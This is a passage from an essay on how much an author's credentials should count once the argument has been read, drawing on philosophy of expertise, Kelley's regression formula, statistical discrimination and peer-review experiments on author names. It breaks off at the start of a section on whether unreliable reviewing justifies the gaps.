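People seldom hear the whole argument, because experts know things that they don't mention. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, said that people rarely give full technical arguments to audiences who can understand them, and that the arguments people do give are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Another commenter noted that mathematicians can be quite sure of a statement long before they can sketch a proof, because they have spent years doing that kind of mathematics. Similarly, the professor may have watched thirty training runs go wrong and described two of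 them in her paper, in which case her position is some evidence about the other twenty-eight.

The missing part may also be an objection. Yudkowsky himself says a good authority is more likely to know of any counter-evidence. The self-taught man might argue flawlessly from three experiments without having heard of a fourth that contradicts them, and the aide would not discover this by rereading his essay. *Against Modesty's Bailey*, a later essay on the same subject, says a smart, informed person's opinion can stop being evidence once you have thought enough about the question and about why that person holds the opinion. The second is hard to do if the person has not told you all their reasons.

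A credential can also bear on a claim independently of the argument, most obviously when the author collected the data. Suppose the self-taught man tests a training method that does nothing, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of making it look effective. If he runs twenty tests, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look like a success, and he could report only that one. Even to a skilled reader, his paper would then look exactly like that of an honest researcher who ran a single test, so evidence about how likely he is to do this still matters after she has read it. A doctorate is only weak evidence of honesty, though, so a habit of publishing every test would reassure her more.

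Lastly, the reader may lack the skill to judge the argument. One commenter imagined a high school student who has checked every line of a proof and found no error, and a mathematician who glances at the proof and calls it invalid. The student has the whole argument in front of him, and a proof doesn't depend on anybody's honesty, but he should at least hesitate before deciding that the mathematician is wrong.

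Yudkowsky stipulates that Arthur can understand the arguments, which would otherwise be "just impressive noises" to him. But people are often wrong about whether they understand something. A commenter who had listened to many popular cranks thought that their audiences usually overestimate how well they can follow technical arguments, and that a partial check can easily miss the one flaw that ruins an argument. Some people protect themselves by refusing to be convinced. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* praises very clever people for not taking certain ideas seriously, such as Bostrom's argument about whether we live in a computer simulation, even though the essay's author has never heard a coherent argument against them.

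Yudkowsky concedes that in practice nobody can completely eliminate reliance on authority, and that judging a single step in an argument may take intuitions that come from thirty years of experience. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he thinks a strong argument easily outweighs that advantage, and says he found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books "because algebra trumps authority".

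He also told Hanson that people tend to trust authority too much when they can partly evaluate the arguments, and would do better to rely more on the arguments. The commenter who had listened to cranks disagreed, and wrote in 2024 that a large part of the public now trusts experts too little. Neither gave figures, and they may have been thinking of different people.

### Whether the argument works in reverse

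Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky had assumed what he set out to prove. The commenter said that rearranging a few words would give an equally plausible argument that authority screens off evidence. Someone replied that evidence often changes what experts believe, but their beliefs never change the evidence.

That reply seems right. If the truth influences the arguments and the arguments influence the experts, then the experts' opinions are irrelevant once you know the arguments, but the arguments still matter if you know only the opinions. Two geologists could be equally confident in their claims even though one has a much better argument. Arthur would learn something by reading both arguments, because a geologist's confidence is only a rough summary of the argument behind it.

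The objection is stronger than it looks, however, because a hearer has only her own impression of an argument, and that may be a worse summary of it than an expert's opinion. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a version of the reversed claim for laypeople. He thinks that once a layperson has identified someone as an expert, the expert's judgement screens off the layperson's own reasons within the expert's domain. He describes a student in an introductory logic course who thinks an argument is clearly invalid. The instructor tells him it is valid but is in too much of a hurry to explain why. Grundmann thinks the student should believe her, even though the argument will still look invalid to him.

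Constantin and Grundmann's *Epistemic Authority* gives a reason for a layperson to stop using his own evidence once he learns what an expert believes. He typically has reason to think that the expert's belief comes from a better evaluation of that evidence. If he kept using it himself, he would be adding a worse evaluation to a better one.

It is not obvious that the student should completely ignore his own, less reliable judgment. Suppose that half of the arguments in the course are valid, that the instructor judges 99 per cent of them correctly and the student 70 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If she calls an argument valid and he calls it invalid, the probability that it is valid is about 98 per cent, compared with 99 per cent based on her judgment alone. Grundmann would be exactly right if the student were equally likely to doubt the instructor when she was right and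 when she was wrong. But the difference between 98 and 99 per cent is too small to matter to the student.

Lackey objects that on such a view a layperson could not reject even an outrageous statement from an expert, such as a doctor's advice to take 4,000 pills an hour. Grundmann answers that laypeople can still use reasons from outside the expert's domain. A layperson can calculate, without medical training, that this dose is more than one pill a second.

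Yudkowsky and Grundmann could both be roughly right, but about different hearers. For a hearer who evaluates the argument about as well as the experts do, the credential adds no evidence beyond the argument. If a hearer evaluates it much worse, their own impressions add almost nothing to the expert's opinion. Most people are in between, so the credential keeps part of its weight for them.

### Why rereading the argument is not a test of skill

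A hearer therefore needs to know how well she evaluates arguments of the relevant kind. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen explains why it would be a mistake for her to judge this by going through the argument again and seeing that it works.

Christensen imagines Alicia, who learns from a reliable source that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla was not, and that either Kayla was born in May or both Layla and Lola were. She correctly infers that Karla was not born in May unless Layla was, and she is 99 per cent sure of it. Then she finds out that somebody slipped her a drug before she started. When she has taken this drug in the past, she has got such problems wrong 30 per cent of the time while feeling clear-headed. Christensen thinks she should now be only about 70 per cent sure.

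Alicia shouldn't try to avoid this by reasoning that the two things she was told are true, that her conclusion follows from them, and that the drug therefore did not affect her this time. This reasoning is correct, but it uses the inference she has reason to doubt. Christensen's rule, which he calls Independence, is roughly that her confidence should reflect how likely someone in her position is to have reached the right answer, estimated without using the support her evidence gives to the conclusion.

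The rule does let her use facts about her reasoning. If the drug had no effect on thoughts about people whose names begin with K or L, she could go back to being nearly certain. Someone can also reason reliably to one conclusion and unreliably to another from the same evidence. In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor uses a single blood test to rule out two diseases, one by simple reasoning and the other by complicated statistics. She then learns she has taken a drug that impairs only statistical thinking. She can remain confident that she has correctly ruled out the first disease, but not the second.

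The aide knows that she has never studied machine learning, which gives her reason to doubt her judgment, much as being drugged would. Suppose she finds the self-taught man's argument convincing and the professor rejects it. She cannot dismiss the professor's opinion as a mistake on the grounds that the argument is sound. She could instead ask the researcher she trusts for ten short arguments about training AI models, half of them with a known flaw, and try to pick out the flawed ones. If she did no better than chance, her being convinced by the man's argument would be very weak evidence that it was sound. Like Christensen's doctor, she might find that she could spot a contradiction but not a bad statistical test.

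Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, thinks views like Christensen's give people's own judgements too large a role. He argues that these views depend on the principle that once someone has made a judgement, the fact that she made it screens off the evidence behind it. The principle has some appeal, because Alicia would be counting the same thing twice if she counted both her evidence and the fact that it had convinced her. But she could also avoid this by letting the evidence screen off the judgement, which is closer to what Yudkowsky recommends.

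Weatherson's main objection is that the principle leads to a regress. If a judgement replaces the evidence for it, then a second judgement that relies on the first should replace the first, a third should replace the second, and so on until no evidence is left. One way out would be to allow only judgements that a person would still make after learning that she had made them. Weatherson shows that this has absurd results for a baseball fan who knows she is slightly overconfident. Whenever she is 75 per cent confident that a team will win, she ought to be 73 per cent confident. But 73 per cent is too high by the same rule, and she would have to keep correcting herself until she reached 50. The only levels of confidence that need no correction are 0, 50 and 100 per cent, so she could never think that a much stronger team would probably, but not certainly, win.

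Weatherson also discusses a tired doctor, Helen, who thinks a drug is probably right for her patient but wants more tests, because it could do harm if she is wrong. She knows that doctors who have been on duty as long as she has are usually too cautious. If she relied on her judgement and this fact about doctors instead of the medical evidence, she should apparently skip the tests and prescribe the drug. Weatherson thinks that would be terrible medicine.

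These examples make a good case that a judgement does not simply replace the evidence for it. Weatherson's view of people who have reason to doubt themselves is harder to accept. Christensen describes a medical resident who has been awake for 36 hours and becomes less confident in a prescription. Weatherson thinks that if the symptoms do support the dose, the resident should go on believing that it is right, though perhaps without believing that he ought to. A review of Weatherson's later book, *Normative Externalism*, calls his general position extreme. The position also gives the resident little guidance, because he would feel just as sure if he had misread the symptoms. Both philosophers would have him get the prescription checked before giving the patient the drug, and the aide should likewise get someone to check any argument that she is not sure she can judge.

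### What a novice can learn from a debate

If the aide cannot get the argument checked, she may still learn something from hearing the two speakers debate. Goldman distinguishes direct from indirect argumentative justification. A hearer has direct justification for a conclusion if she is justified in believing the premises and in believing that they strongly support it. She has indirect justification if she infers from how well a speaker argues that he knows more than his opponent and is therefore probably right.

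Screening off requires direct justification, which is hard for novices to get because many of the premises are esoteric. Goldman adds that novices don't know many of the possible objections or replies. But the aide can check what he calls exoteric statements, which fall outside the expert's domain. If the self-taught man says that a company released a model a week after it failed a safety test, the aide can look up the dates herself, so his education is irrelevant to that claim.

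For the rest of the debate, the aide has to use indirect justification, such as noticing which speaker leaves the other's points unanswered. Goldman thinks quick, smooth answers can also be a sign of knowledge, though a much weaker one. She is then treating the arguments as evidence about the speakers, just as she treats a doctorate, so the doctorate still gives her evidence after she has heard the arguments.

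Suppose the aide thinks a competent speaker is four times as likely as an incompetent one to perform as well as the self-taught man did, whether or not the speaker has a doctorate. In the earlier example of an established field, such a performance would raise the chance that a speaker is competent from 4.7 per cent to about 16 per cent without a doctorate, and from 40 per cent to about 73 per cent with one. If the aide could judge the arguments directly and found them equally good, she would have little reason to favour either speaker's conclusion.

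The two kinds of justification are easy to confuse. A listener who feels she followed a whole lecture may only have noticed that the lecturer was clear and confident. She could check whether she understood the argument by trying to explain it to someone else without her notes.

### A proof, an experiment and a forecast

How much an author's credentials matter after someone has read the argument depends a great deal on the kind of argument. A short proof comes closest to making them completely irrelevant. For example, any two odd numbers add up to an even number, because (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1). A reader who remembers some school algebra can check this in a minute, and should be equally sure of it whether it came from a famous mathematician or a child. The whole argument is on the page, it relies on no data, and if every step is valid, there is no counter-evidence to find.

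With a proof, then, only the reader's skill can be lacking, but for a long proof that is a serious problem. Heegner's proof was there for anyone to read in 1952, but mathematicians who had not learned the theory behind it were going by what other people said. (Computers can now check many proofs, which reduces the need for skilled readers.)

An author's credentials matter more when a paper reports an experiment, because a skilled reader can check whether the results support the conclusion but has to trust that the author's results are real and complete. Authors can reduce the need for this trust by publishing their data and code, or by announcing in advance which tests they will run. Once an independent laboratory has repeated the experiment, the original author's credentials hardly matter, although the reader is now trusting the second laboratory too.

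Reading the argument for a long forecast does little to make the author's credentials irrelevant. An essay might argue in ten steps that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are true is about 35 per cent. A reader who puts each step at 95 per cent will get about 60 per cent, and it is very hard to show that either number is wrong. A catastrophe could also happen in some way that the essay leaves out, so neither the author nor the reader has the complete argument.

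Yudkowsky recognised a similar limit in his comments. He said his advice does not apply to questions such as global warming, where so many observations are relevant that people who try to check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to decide which authority to trust. On climate change, the public can still reasonably rely on a large field of experts who mostly agree.

With forecasts of AI catastrophe, by contrast, reading the essay does not make its author's credentials irrelevant, but they were weak evidence to begin with, since nobody has a record of getting such questions right. A prize or a professorship should therefore change a reader's estimate only slightly, even if the reader cannot evaluate the argument. The aide would do better to assess each step of the forecast separately. If one step is that a certain kind of training teaches models to hide their deception,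 other researchers can test it, and once they have, the author's education no longer matters for that step. If another is that governments will respond too slowly, she will have to rely partly on somebody's judgement, and a doctorate in machine learning is no reason to choose the professor's.

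## How much weight credentials keep when evaluation is unreliable

Referees make mistakes, so a score is only evidence of a paper's quality. Suppose a referee gives 70 points out of 100 to two papers, one by a professor and one by a man without a degree. If professors' papers are better on average, her best estimate of quality should be higher for the professor's paper, by an amount that depends on how reliable her scores are. She may seem prejudiced if she rates that paper higher, since she gave both the same score.

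The reliability of an evaluation, r, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. It is 0 if the scores are pure noise and 1 if they are perfect.

### Kelley's formula

Suppose that professors' papers have an average quality of 60 and papers by people without degrees an average of 50. Within each group, quality has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 10 points. The referee's errors also have a standard deviation of 10, average out to zero and have nothing to do with quality. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so

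r = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error) = 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5.

A professor's paper that scores 70 may deserve that score, but the referee may also have overrated a paper of quality 60 or underrated one of quality 80. Overrating is more likely, because more professors' papers are near 60 than near 80. Since quality and error vary equally, the best guess is that each contributed half of the 10 points above the professors' average of 60, so the best estimate of the paper's quality is 65. The other paper scored 20 points above its group's average of 50, and the same reasoning gives an estimate of 60.

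For any reliability, the referee should keep a fraction of the distance between the score and the group average. The best fraction is the covariance of quality and score (a measure of how much they vary together) divided by the variance of the scores. Because the errors are unrelated to quality, that covariance is simply the variance of quality, which makes the fraction r:

best estimate = group average + r × (score − group average) = r × score + (1 − r) × group average.

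Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, attributes such estimates to the psychologist Truman Kelley. If the reliability, r, is 0, everyone in a group gets the group average. If r is 1, everyone gets their own score, so the credential is irrelevant, as it is to a reader who can fully evaluate an argument. At r = 0.9, the two papers get 69 and 68.

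Economists use the same formula to explain statistical discrimination, in which an employer treats two applicants with the same test score differently because their groups have different averages. Edmund Phelps proposed such a model in 1972, and Aigner and Cain worked out its consequences in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977). They assume that ability and error are normally distributed, so the best estimate of ability is a straight-line function of the test score. In the version that matches the two papers, they also assume that both groups have the same variances, so the same r applies to everyone.

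The assumption of equal variances can easily fail. A referee may judge people outside her profession less accurately because they use unfamiliar terms, as Heegner did. Suppose both groups have an average of 60, but r is 0.5 for professors and 0.3 for everyone else. If a journal accepts papers with an estimated quality of at least 65, a professor needs a score of 70 and anyone else needs nearly 77. Low-scoring outsiders get higher estimates than low-scoring professors, but the journal rejects both. Aigner and Cain describe a similar model of hiring, in which a group with equal ability is at a disadvantage because employers hire only the highest-rated applicants. They suggest tests designed for each group, and an editor could likewise look for a referee who knows the author's terminology.

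### When a gap becomes suspicious

A reliability of 0.5 is realistic. In 2014 the organisers of the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two independent committees review 10 per cent of the submissions. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.546 between the committees' scores, after an adjustment for reviewers who marked harshly or generously. This correlation is an estimate of the scores' reliability. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2023) found that a second round of reviewing would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

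Reliability measures agreement, however, and referees can agree on something other than what the hearer cares about. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) found no correlation between scores and later citations for papers accepted in 2014, but they did find one for 680 rejected papers they traced. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality too, but the referees seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

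More readings make an evaluation more reliable. If nine referees make independent errors, averaging their scores divides the variance of the error by nine, from 100 to about 11, and r rises to 100/111, or 0.9. The general rule, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, is that n readings have a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). If the average score stays at 70, the estimates are:

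| Independent readings | Reliability | Professor's paper | Other paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 67.5 | 65 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 69 | 68 | 1 |

A five-point gap after one reading does not prove prejudice, but the same gap after nine readings is much harder to defend. The gap equals (1 − r) times the difference between the group averages, so after nine readings the hearer would have to believe that the averages were 50 points apart, although she began by thinking they were 10 apart. This puts Allport's test for prejudice in numerical form.

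She might still have an innocent explanation. Nine referees who learned the subject from the same textbook will make some of the same mistakes. If half of the variance of each referee's error is common to all nine, r rises only to about 0.64, and the gap should still be about 3.6 points. She may also be predicting the author's next paper, and nine readings of one paper are weak evidence of whether the author can write another as good. But neither explanation would justify a gap that did not shrink at all.

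A shrinking gap does not prove that the referee's beliefs are accurate either. Suppose the man's group actually averages 58, but the referee thinks it averages 50. After one reading she underrates his paper by four points, and after nine by only 0.8. The extra readings have removed most of the effect of her mistake, but she still believes the group's average is 50.

The formula also never reverses a gap when both groups have the same reliability and the same scores. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, found a reversal on a large website where users evaluate one another's posts. They assigned posts to accounts that differed in gender and past evaluations. Women's posts did worse than men's on accounts with no evaluations, but better on accounts with a series of positive ones. They conclude that biased beliefs caused the discrimination. This could happen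 if some users underrate women and others, knowing this, take a woman's good record as evidence of exceptional work. A self-taught researcher with a long list of publications might benefit in the same way.

### Counting the credential more than once

Suppose three referees read two papers, one of them by a professor, and each referee gives both papers 70. The referees know who wrote each paper, and each correctly applies the formula with r = 0.5, reporting 65 for the professor's paper and 60 for the other. The editor averages the reports, which leaves a gap of 5. But three readings together have a reliability of 0.75, so the best estimates are 67.5 and 65, a gap of 2.5. The credential therefore has twice the effect it should, even though each referee weighed their own evidence correctly.

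The mistake arises because each referee uses the group average to make up for having only one reading, while the editor has three. If she treats the reports as raw scores and applies the formula again, she will do even worse. She will get about 63.8 and 57.5, a gap of 6.25, which is larger than any referee thought it should be.

Forecasters have the same problem when they combine opinions. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of a coin that comes up heads some unknown fraction of the time, with every fraction equally likely beforehand. Two experts each see a separate toss land heads, and each correctly estimates the fraction at 2/3. Their average is also 2/3, but someone who saw both tosses would estimate 3/4. Both experts started from the same estimate of 1/2, and a simple average counts it twice. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains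 that the combined forecast needs to include that starting estimate only once.

*On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review* (McCutcheon, 2020) points out that an editor who knows how the referees adjusted their scores can reconstruct the raw scores and proceed from there. In this example, the editor subtracts half the group average from each report and doubles the result, which gives 70 for both papers. In practice she won't know how much each referee adjusted, and the referees may not know either. It would be simpler to hide the names from the referees and let the editor consider the credential once, at the end.

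The legislator's aide could make this mistake even without referees. If she asks three colleagues what they think of the self-taught man's essay, all three may already have marked it down because he has no degree. She should ask them what is wrong with the essay and whether they would think the same of it if a professor had written it.

### Where the averages come from

The formula is only as accurate as the group averages it uses. Aigner and Cain argue that employers will not keep using wrong averages, because an employer who underrates a group loses money to competitors who don't. This argument is much less persuasive for academic work, because a journal that rejects good papers by outsiders may never find out and will not go bankrupt as a result.

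Researchers have also paid little attention to mistaken beliefs about group averages. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reviewed the empirical economics literature from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7 per cent of papers considered inaccurate beliefs. A researcher who ignores such beliefs may mistake them for dislike of the group or for accurate generalisations about it.

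Even an accurate group average may partly result from earlier exclusion. Aigner and Cain assume that when groups of workers differ in average skill, the usual cause is discrimination before they entered the labour market, such as worse schooling. Similarly, a researcher without a university post may write weaker papers because he has no colleagues to criticise his drafts and cannot afford to run large models. His group's average would then be a good guide to the quality of his paper, but not to what he could do with a post.

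Fair use of the formula can also make a group look worse than it is. Suppose again that the averages are 60 and 50, that r is 0.5, and that a journal accepts papers with an estimated quality of at least 65. About 31 per cent of the professors' papers and 6.7 per cent of the others are that good, but with one reading each, the journal accepts about 24 per cent of the professors' papers and 1.7 per cent of the others. If both groups submitted the same number of papers, professors would have written between four and five times as many good papers as the other group, but the journal would publish 14 times as many of theirs.

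Anyone who then judged the two groups by how much they publish would greatly overestimate the difference between them. Heesen and Romeijn (2019) prove a related result in *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*: even impartial editing puts less prominent research programmes at a disadvantage. To judge the quality of outsiders' work, a hearer should therefore look at a random sample of their submissions, including rejected papers.

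### Whether it is fair to use a group average

Many people would object to the formula even if the averages were right. The economist Lester Thurow defined statistical discrimination as judging an individual by the average characteristics of a group instead of by "his or her own characteristics". The man without a degree could fairly complain that his paper is judged partly by papers other people wrote. Suppose his paper and the professor's both have a true quality of 75. With one reading, the journal in the last example has a 69 per cent chance of accepting the professor's paper and a 31 per cent chance of accepting his.

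Aigner and Cain reply that Thurow's definition means nothing until he explains which characteristics are a person's own. A test score seems to be one, but an employer can interpret it only by knowing how people with that score usually perform. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to avoid generalisations altogether, but it doesn't show that all generalisations are equally fair. A person without a degree can raise their own score by writing a better paper, but can do almost nothing about the average quality of papers by people without degrees.

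He also belongs to more than one group, and Brennan notes that a person has, in theory, one of these estimates for each subgroup they belong to. If people who have run their own experiments on AI models write papers with an average quality of 65, the man's score of 70 gives an estimate of 67.5 instead of 60. The formula does not determine which group to use. The best choice is usually the narrowest one for which the hearer has good data, and what the man has done will often define a narrower group than his lack of a degree.

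Heesen (2017), in *When journal editors play favorites*, thinks an editor can treat authors unfairly even while choosing better papers. In his model, the editor knows some authors personally and so knows how good their papers usually are. Using this knowledge raises the average quality of what she publishes, but she will reject papers from a good author she doesn't know that she would have accepted from an equally good acquaintance. Heesen calls this a testimonial injustice because the editor could avoid it by hiding the authors' names from herself. It would not be one on Fricker's usual account, since the editor is not prejudiced, but it may still be unfair. Heesen is inclined to think the same about judging papers by academic affiliation, but leaves that argument for later work.

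The obvious reply is that readers matter too, and they are worse off if an editor ignores evidence. If the paper is about the dose of a drug, patients may be worse off as well. The strength of this reply depends on how much the credential reduces the editor's error. In the original example, with one reading and groups of equal size, her typical error is about 7.1 points if she uses the credential and about 7.5 if she ignores it and treats all the papers as one group. A second reading without the credential would reduce the error to about 6.0, so the man is asking her to give up less accuracy than she could gain by finding another referee.

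McCutcheon replies to Heesen that an editor can use what she knows about some authors and still be fair if she spends more effort on those she doesn't know. In his version of Heesen's model, a journal that gets the same number of reviews for every paper accepts 5.1 per cent of papers by authors the editor knows and 4.2 per cent of the rest. If it gets two reviews for unfamiliar authors and one for familiar ones, it accepts 4.2 per cent of papers from each group, and the accepted papers are equally good on average.

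This works less neatly for credentials, because Heesen assumes that the authors an editor knows are no better on average than the others. But it still helps. If the man's paper of quality 75 gets two readings and the professor's gets one, the man's chance of acceptance rises from 31 to 64 per cent, close to the professor's 69. When a second reading takes an afternoon, an editor has little excuse for relying on the credential instead. Heegner's proof, however, took Birch more than a year to check, and few editors could ask a referee for that much time.

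## What peer review experiments show about names and affiliations

If referees' readings are unreliable, a referee who knows that a distinguished person wrote a paper has some reason to rate it higher. Researchers have tried to measure how much referees do this. Some researchers give referees the same paper under different names. Others compare papers whose authors the referees could identify with papers whose authors they probably could not. Nearly all the authors in these studies are academics or work for companies, so the results concern fame and institutional rank and are only indirect evidence of how referees would treat someone without a degree.

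### The same paper under different names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) found that an author's name had a very large effect on reviews. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a research associate at the same institute. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and the main comparison uses 313 reports from referees whose invitations named no author. Each of these referees then received a manuscript that named Smith, Inoua or no author.

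| Name on the manuscript | Referees recommending rejection | Referees recommending acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| No name | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

The paper was not online, so referees could not look up who wrote it. The two men had the same affiliation, so it cannot explain the difference. But the experiment used only one paper, and referees who saw no name split almost evenly on whether to reject it, so a name could easily have swayed them either way. A name would probably matter less for a paper that was obviously good or bad. The referees also knew that their reports would be part of a study, but not what it was about.

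Other referees saw the author's name in the invitation. Of those who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review Smith's paper and 28.5 per cent Inoua's. Referees who accepted Inoua's paper after seeing his name judged it less harshly than those who learned his name later, and their verdicts were not significantly worse than those on the anonymous version. So at a journal that names authors in its invitations, there is stronger evidence that fame helps an author than that being unknown hurts one.

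An institution's name seems to matter much less than a Nobel laureate's name. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract from their own discipline. The abstract's author was listed at a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one or a less prestigious one abroad. The ratings hardly differed, and any average effect was probably no larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Only two of 36 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as would be expected by chance, and one of those favoured the less prestigious university.

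These scientists had nothing at stake, and they may have read more carefully than a busy referee would. Still, the two results are compatible, because even the best universities employ many people who write ordinary papers. An affiliation is therefore much weaker evidence about a particular paper than the name of someone with 54,000 citations.

### Hiding names at conferences and journals

In 2017 Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin published an experiment on 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. Four referees reviewed each paper, and only two of them could see the authors' names. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by about 1.6, both for papers by famous authors and for papers from top universities, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to a little over 60 per cent. The experiment covered far more papers than the one with Smith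 and Inoua, but in 2019 Shah and two colleagues raised concerns about its design and statistical methods, which Shah points to in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (2023).

The machine learning conference ICLR began hiding authors' names from referees in 2018. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, studied 5,027 of its submissions from around that time. They first looked for a steady change in scores across all levels of prestige, measured by authors' citations, and found none. They then divided the papers into thirds and found that scores for the most cited third of authors fell between 2017 and 2018, while scores for the other two thirds did not change significantly. There was no such shift between 2018 and 2019, when names were hidden in both years, which makes it more likely that the new policy was responsible.

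The lower scores had no significant effect on whose papers were accepted, probably because many of the famous authors' papers were well above the acceptance threshold. Referees also disagreed with one another more after the change. If seeing the same famous name had led them to give similar scores, some of their earlier agreement was not evidence that they had judged the papers well.

Some older experiments had different results. Sun and colleagues describe one by the economist Rebecca Blank, who randomly hid authors' names on some of the 1,498 papers in her sample from the *American Economic Review*. Hiding them made no significant difference to authors at the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked institutions, but those at mid-ranked institutions did better when referees could see who they were. In another study, more productive authors got better evaluations when their names were hidden.

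The most encouraging evidence for unknown authors comes from physics. Between November 2020 and December 2021, 49 of IOP Publishing's 57 journals began encouraging, but not requiring, authors to remove their names from submissions. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*, analysed 156,015 submissions from before and after the change. Because journals adopted the policy in different months, the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that had not yet switched.

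For first authors with no citations, the policy raised the chance of a positive review by 2.4 percentage points and the chance of acceptance by 5.6 points. The chance of acceptance fell by 4.6 points for first authors with 1 to 100 citations, and by a statistically insignificant 2.2 points for those with more. Only 22 per cent of papers submitted under the policy were anonymous, so the effect on authors who removed their names must have been larger. Smirnova and colleagues estimate that, if the policy worked only by hiding names, anonymity raised an uncited author's chance of acceptance by 19 points.

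The policy had no significant effect on the editors' first sift, which is reassuring because the editors could still see the names. But several of the results are only just statistically significant. The researchers also found citation records for only 54 per cent of lead authors, and an uncited first author may be a student whose supervisor is well known in the field.

### Separating quality from a premium for the name

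In November 2025 a software fault at OpenReview, the website that ICLR and other AI conferences use for reviewing, revealed who had written and reviewed which papers. In response, some people called for fully open reviewing. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 to study who would gain from that.

ICLR hides authors' names from referees but lets authors post preprints online, where referees can find them. Zhao and colleagues treated a paper as open if a preprint appeared before reviewing began, and as blind if none appeared until after the decisions. They left out papers posted in between. Among papers that received a decision, 5,189 were open and 6,700 were blind.

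They placed institutions in ten tiers, using a world ranking for universities and an AI model's judgement for companies. They then calculated how much a paper's average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose with each step up the tiers. The p-value in the table is the probability of finding a difference between these slopes at least as large as the one observed if the true slopes were equal.

| Whose institution counts | Slope, blind papers | Slope, open papers | p-value of the difference |
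|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.306 |
| Author at the most prestigious institution | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.041 |
| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.008 |

Averaging over all authors, a blind paper from the top tier would score about 0.45 points higher than one from the bottom tier, since there are nine steps between them. The referees probably did not know who wrote these papers, so they must have been responding mainly to something in the papers themselves, such as better experiments or clearer writing. Among open papers, the gap would be about 0.64 points. If quality rises with institutional rank equally fast in both groups, the extra 0.19 points are due to the name. In that case, about 70 per cent of the advantage that prestigious institutions have among open papers would remain if nobody knew who wrote them.

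Comparing the open papers with the blind ones gives some idea of how much of the 0.64 points came from favouritism and how much from better work. With only the open papers, a critic of peer review could have mistakenly attributed all of it to favouritism, or a defender all of it to better work.

The result is not very secure, however. The difference is far from significant when only the first author's institution counts. This might be because the first author is often a student, and referees are more likely to recognise a senior colleague's name. The stronger results may also be partly luck. A simple correction for three tests would raise the p-value of 0.008 to 0.024, which is still fairly good evidence, but would raise 0.041 to about 0.12.

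The larger problem is that authors decide whether and when to post a preprint. An experiment would assign papers at random, so the open and blind papers would be alike on average. If famous laboratories posted only their best work early while everyone else posted whatever they had, prestigious institutions would have an especially large lead among open papers even if no referee ever looked up an author. Authors with open papers do come from higher-ranked universities, with an average world rank of 343 compared with 427 for those with blind papers. That difference alone would not make the slope steeper, but it shows that the people who post early differ from those who don't.

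For this reason, Zhao and colleagues say readers should treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of reputation. That seems too strong, because other errors make the gap too small. Many referees of open papers will not have seen the preprint. Shah cites a study of the 2019 NeurIPS conference in which only 21 per cent of the papers that were online had been seen by at least one referee. Some referees of blind papers will also have guessed who wrote them, and others may have found out from the leak in November 2025. If few referees in the open group knew who the authors were, those few may have added much more than 0.19 points to their scores.

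Rank most affected a paper's chance of reaching a rating of around 4.5, which is close to ICLR's borderline for acceptance. When rank was measured by the most prestigious author's institution, each step up the tiers raised an open paper's chance of reaching 4.5 by 2.5 percentage points, but its chance of reaching 7 by only 0.3. Many papers have ratings near the borderline, so even if a name added the same amount to every rating, it would push more papers past 4.5 than past 7. The difference therefore does not show that referees rely more on names when they are unsure.

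The study also provides very little evidence about people like the self-taught man. Zhao and colleagues assigned no tier to an institution they could not identify, so an independent researcher writing alone would not appear in these figures.

AI models that review papers seem to respond to reputation too. Zhao and colleagues had five models rate 600 of the submissions, changing only the description of the author. Four of the models gave the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points more when its author was described as a famous senior researcher rather than a little-known one. Across all five, the gap averaged 0.39 points when the models saw only the abstract and 0.32 when they saw the full main text. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that an older model, GPT-4o-mini, gave papers lower quality scores when they appeared to come from less prestigious universities, though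 the effects on its recommendations to reject were smaller and mostly fragile.

### Whether unreliable reviewing justifies the gaps

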